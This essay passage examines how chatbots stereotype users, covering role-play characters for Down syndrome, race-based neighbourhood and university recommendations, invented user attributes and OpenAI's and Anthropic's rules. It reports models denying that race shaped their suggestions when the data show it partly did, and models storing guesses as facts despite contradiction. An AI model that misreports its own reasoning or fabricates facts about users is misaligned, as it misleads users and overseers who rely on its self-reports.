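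Participants found the content largely accurate. The characters mentioned Taylor Swift, cooking, checklists and visual schedules, all of which participants recognised from people they knew or worked with. But the characters' manner bothered them. The characters were cheerful about everything ("everything has an exclamation point", one participant complained), and their long, polished answers reminded another of a job interview. The idea that people with Down syndrome are always happy is an old stereotype, and a character can convey it without saying anything false.

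The researchers had added a program that flags stereotyped sentences. It did almost perfectly on test sentences about Down syndrome, but there were only 34 of them, and GPT-4 had written most of the material they came from. In the interviews, participants found subtler problems that the program had missed. Because it checks one sentence at a time, it is poorly suited to catching a character who is merely cheerful in every sentence.

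Even the menus offended participants. The system offered no age above 40 because its source material covered people aged 10 to 40, but participants took the limit as a claim that people with Down syndrome die young.

The interviews are weaker evidence about what is true of people with Down syndrome, because none of the ten participants spoke as a person with the condition. One participant thought only very high-functioning people could do some of the jobs on offer, such as customer service. Ten interviews can't show whether that view is accurate or another stereotype.

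Wu and colleagues also suggest that different users need different role-play characters. Trainee carers would benefit from practising with one that speaks as people with Down syndrome do, often briefly and with changing moods. A design team might learn more from one that explains a person's needs in a carer's voice.

### Users who mention who they are

A student who asks for university recommendations and adds that she is Black may want historically Black colleges on the list, or she may have mentioned her race only in passing. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, tested how seven chatbots handled such requests. They generated about 120,000 requests for recommendations of universities, or of neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. Some gave no hint of the user's race. Others stated it ("keep in mind, I am Black"), used a dialect, or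 mentioned something people associate with a racial group, such as volunteering for an organisation that mainly serves Black communities.

The researchers used official statistics to find the racial make-up of each recommended place. When non-White users stated their race, the recommendations shifted strongly towards their group. The shift was smaller but still consistent when the request only contained an association with the group. Dialect alone had little effect. The researchers then asked each chatbot whether race had influenced its suggestions. The table shows the average share of Black residents in the neighbourhoods that four of the chatbots recommended to Black users.

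| Model | Race not revealed | Revealed, and the model denied using it | Revealed, and the model admitted using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 15.9% | 35.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.5% | 17.1% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.3% | 17.8% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.2% | 11.7% | 55.2% |

So the denials were partly wrong, although the shifts the models denied were much smaller than the ones they reported. A user who worries that a model is stereotyping can't find out just by asking it.

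Some of the recommendations were also caricatures in that they varied too little. When users said they were Black, Llama 3.1 70B kept suggesting the same few neighbourhoods, home to only 7.8 percent of the three cities' Black residents. The neighbourhoods Gemini 1.5 Pro suggested were home to over 50 percent. The real distribution of residents is an imperfect standard here, because a short list of good places to live should be narrower than a census. That distribution also partly reflects lenders and landlords having kept Black people out of other areas, and an assistant that reproduced it exactly would carry that exclusion into its recommendations.

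Users who revealed nothing about themselves got recommendations close to those White users received, so leaving race out did not make the advice neutral. Non-White users had to say more about themselves to get equally suitable suggestions. Caricature harms users when it steers them towards places they never asked for, and shrinkage harms users who differ from the model's default.

Newer models still guess a great deal about their users. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented users, then gave the models six tasks, such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the user's home. A third of the users fitted common stereotypes, a third defied them (such as a kindergarten teacher who knits and lifts 500 pounds), and a third did neither. Another model sorted the 12 models' 143,616 claims about the users into stated facts,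 reasonable inferences, stereotypes and fabrications, with the last two counted as unsupported.

| Kind of user | Stereotypes | Fabrications | All unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical | 12.7% | 32.1% | 44.8% |
| Neutral | 12.0% | 31.8% | 43.9% |
| Counter-stereotypical | 7.6% | 29.4% | 37.0% |

Most of the unsupported claims were inventions rather than stereotypes. For example, if a software engineer mentions a cat and a climbing trip, the model is more likely to make up house plants than to describe the minimalist flat that engineers supposedly live in. Neutral users had almost the same rate as stereotypical users, so the difference in the headline comparison arose mainly because defying a stereotype lowered the rate. Perhaps the unusual facts gave the models something specific to write about. If so, individuating information had some of the effect it should.

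The scoring reflects one side of the moral dispute. It counts a guess as unsupported even when it is true of the user, because the assistant had no way to know. That rule is fair for a letter of recommendation, but less fair when the user has asked for a guess, as in "Describe what you think my apartment/home looks like". The home task had the highest rate of unsupported claims, at 57.8 percent, and the gift task had the lowest, at 27.0 percent.

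A guess does more harm once the assistant stores it as a fact. In a small trial with two invented users, GPT-5.5's notes grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes to 125 over eight rounds of conversation. The instructions told models to keep old entries unless a new message contradicted them, which inflated the totals. But GPT-5.5 also kept "urban professional lifestyle" after the user contradicted it by describing visiting a big city for the first time. Sun and colleagues propose labelling every stored item as stated, inferred from evidence, or generated without evidence.

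Labels would remove much of the danger, and so would telling users when their identity has shaped an answer, as Kantharuban and colleagues recommend. The two sides can still disagree about whether an assistant should act on a likely guess or ask first. Asking takes only one sentence, which is a reason to ask first. But a user who has just said that she is Black and wants a list of universities may reasonably be annoyed if the assistant asks whether her race matters to the request.

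### Decisions about a named person

The usefulness of a group average differs greatly among hiring, credit and medical care. Two invented cases illustrate this, using the rule for updating odds from the previous section. In the first, 95 percent of one group and 92 percent of another repay their loans, and a clean credit record is four times as common among people who repay as among those who don't. An applicant with a clean record has a 98.7 percent chance of repaying if she is from the first group and 97.9 percent if she is from the second. In the second case, a disease affects 1 in 100 people of one ancestry and 1 in 1,000 of another, and a positive test is 18 times as common among people who have the disease as among those who don't. After a positive test, the chance of disease is 15 percent for a patient from the first group and under 2 percent for one from the second.

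A lender who ignores the group loses almost nothing, but a doctor who ignores it may miss one patient's illness or treat another needlessly. Shrinkage is therefore nearly harmless in lending but dangerous in medicine. Caricature is bad in both, because a lender who sees the second group as bad risks will turn away people who would almost certainly have repaid, and a doctor with an exaggerated idea of who gets a disease will stop looking for it in everyone else.

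The two sides still disagree about credit. Even a difference of 0.8 points is worth money to a lender with a million customers, and the lender can argue that ignoring it makes safer borrowers pay for riskier ones. The other side replies that the same people would pay for their group's average with every lender, however reliable they were themselves. In medicine the two sides mostly agree, because the patient benefits from the group information. They would disagree again if a hospital used the same figures to decide who gets scarce treatment.

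The law often requires restraint even when a group average is accurate. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court ruled against a pension plan that took larger contributions from female employees because women live longer on average. The Court accepted the average but found the plan unlawful because the law protects individuals, and many women do not outlive the average man. The Australian Government's *Fairness*, guidance for people planning to use AI, notes that discrimination by age, disability, race, sex and several other attributes is unlawful in certain areas of public life. Outside those areas, it asks planners to document their own definition of fairness and the priorities they balanced.

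Policy documents can be vaguer. The Biden White House's policy statement *Algorithmic Discrimination Protections*, now only an archived page, defines algorithmic discrimination as "unjustified different treatment or impacts" that disfavour people because of race, sex, age or a similar classification. This leaves open whether a true average can justify different treatment, which is what the two sides dispute.

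### What developers' rules decide

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. In the October 2025 edition (revised in December 2025 and August 2026), root rules rank highest, and nobody can override them. Instructions from OpenAI's system messages come next, followed by those from developers who build products on the model, then those from users. Guidelines rank lowest, and context alone can override them. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing.

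The pirate rule allows characters who don't talk like an assistant. It doesn't specify how typical a pirate should be, or whether a thousand pirates may all be alike. The December 2025 revision adds that the model should refuse sexualised or violent immersive role-play with users aged 13 to 17. This limit itself treats people by group, much like a fixed retirement age for pilots.

When users mention their identity, the model may adapt to it, because context and a user's history can override a guideline. In OpenAI's own consumer products, however, personalisation must never override anything ranked above a guideline. The document also recommends asking clarifying questions when an action depends on assumptions about what the user wants. These rules leave the model to judge what a retired user thinks about buses.

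The rules come closest to addressing decisions about named people when they give sharing "inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person" as an example of an error. This example doesn't cover a true average that damages someone's chances, because the average is accurate. OpenAI also promises not to allow "targeted or scaled exclusion". A hiring tool that rejected every member of a group would presumably break that promise, but it is less clear whether a tool that took two points off each member's score because of a real difference would. If two root rules conflict, the model should default to inaction, so when the conflict is over whether to state a fact, the default favors withholding it.

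*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, discusses an earlier edition of the Model Spec that had rules titled "Uphold fairness" and "Avoid hateful content directed at protected groups". The second title is fairly clear about caricature. The first is ambiguous, because a lender who ignores group averages and one who bases rates on them can each call the result fair.

Anthropic relies more on general principles. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their makers' rules, contrasts OpenAI's detailed guidelines with the "constitution" of behavioural principles that Anthropic uses to train its models. Anthropic described its Claude 4 models as trained to be "helpful, honest, and harmless". Those aims mostly agree when the question is about a group. If it is about a job applicant from a group with a truly lower average, honesty could favour mentioning the average and harmlessness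 could favour leaving it out. Anthropic's description doesn't rank these aims.

OpenAI's ranking also leaves out the person a model is judging. The employer who sets up a hiring tool has a developer's authority, and the recruiter who types into it has a user's. The applicant has neither, and her CV carries no authority because it is quoted text. An instruction from her not to judge her by her age would not bind the model, so she depends on OpenAI's other rules and on the law.
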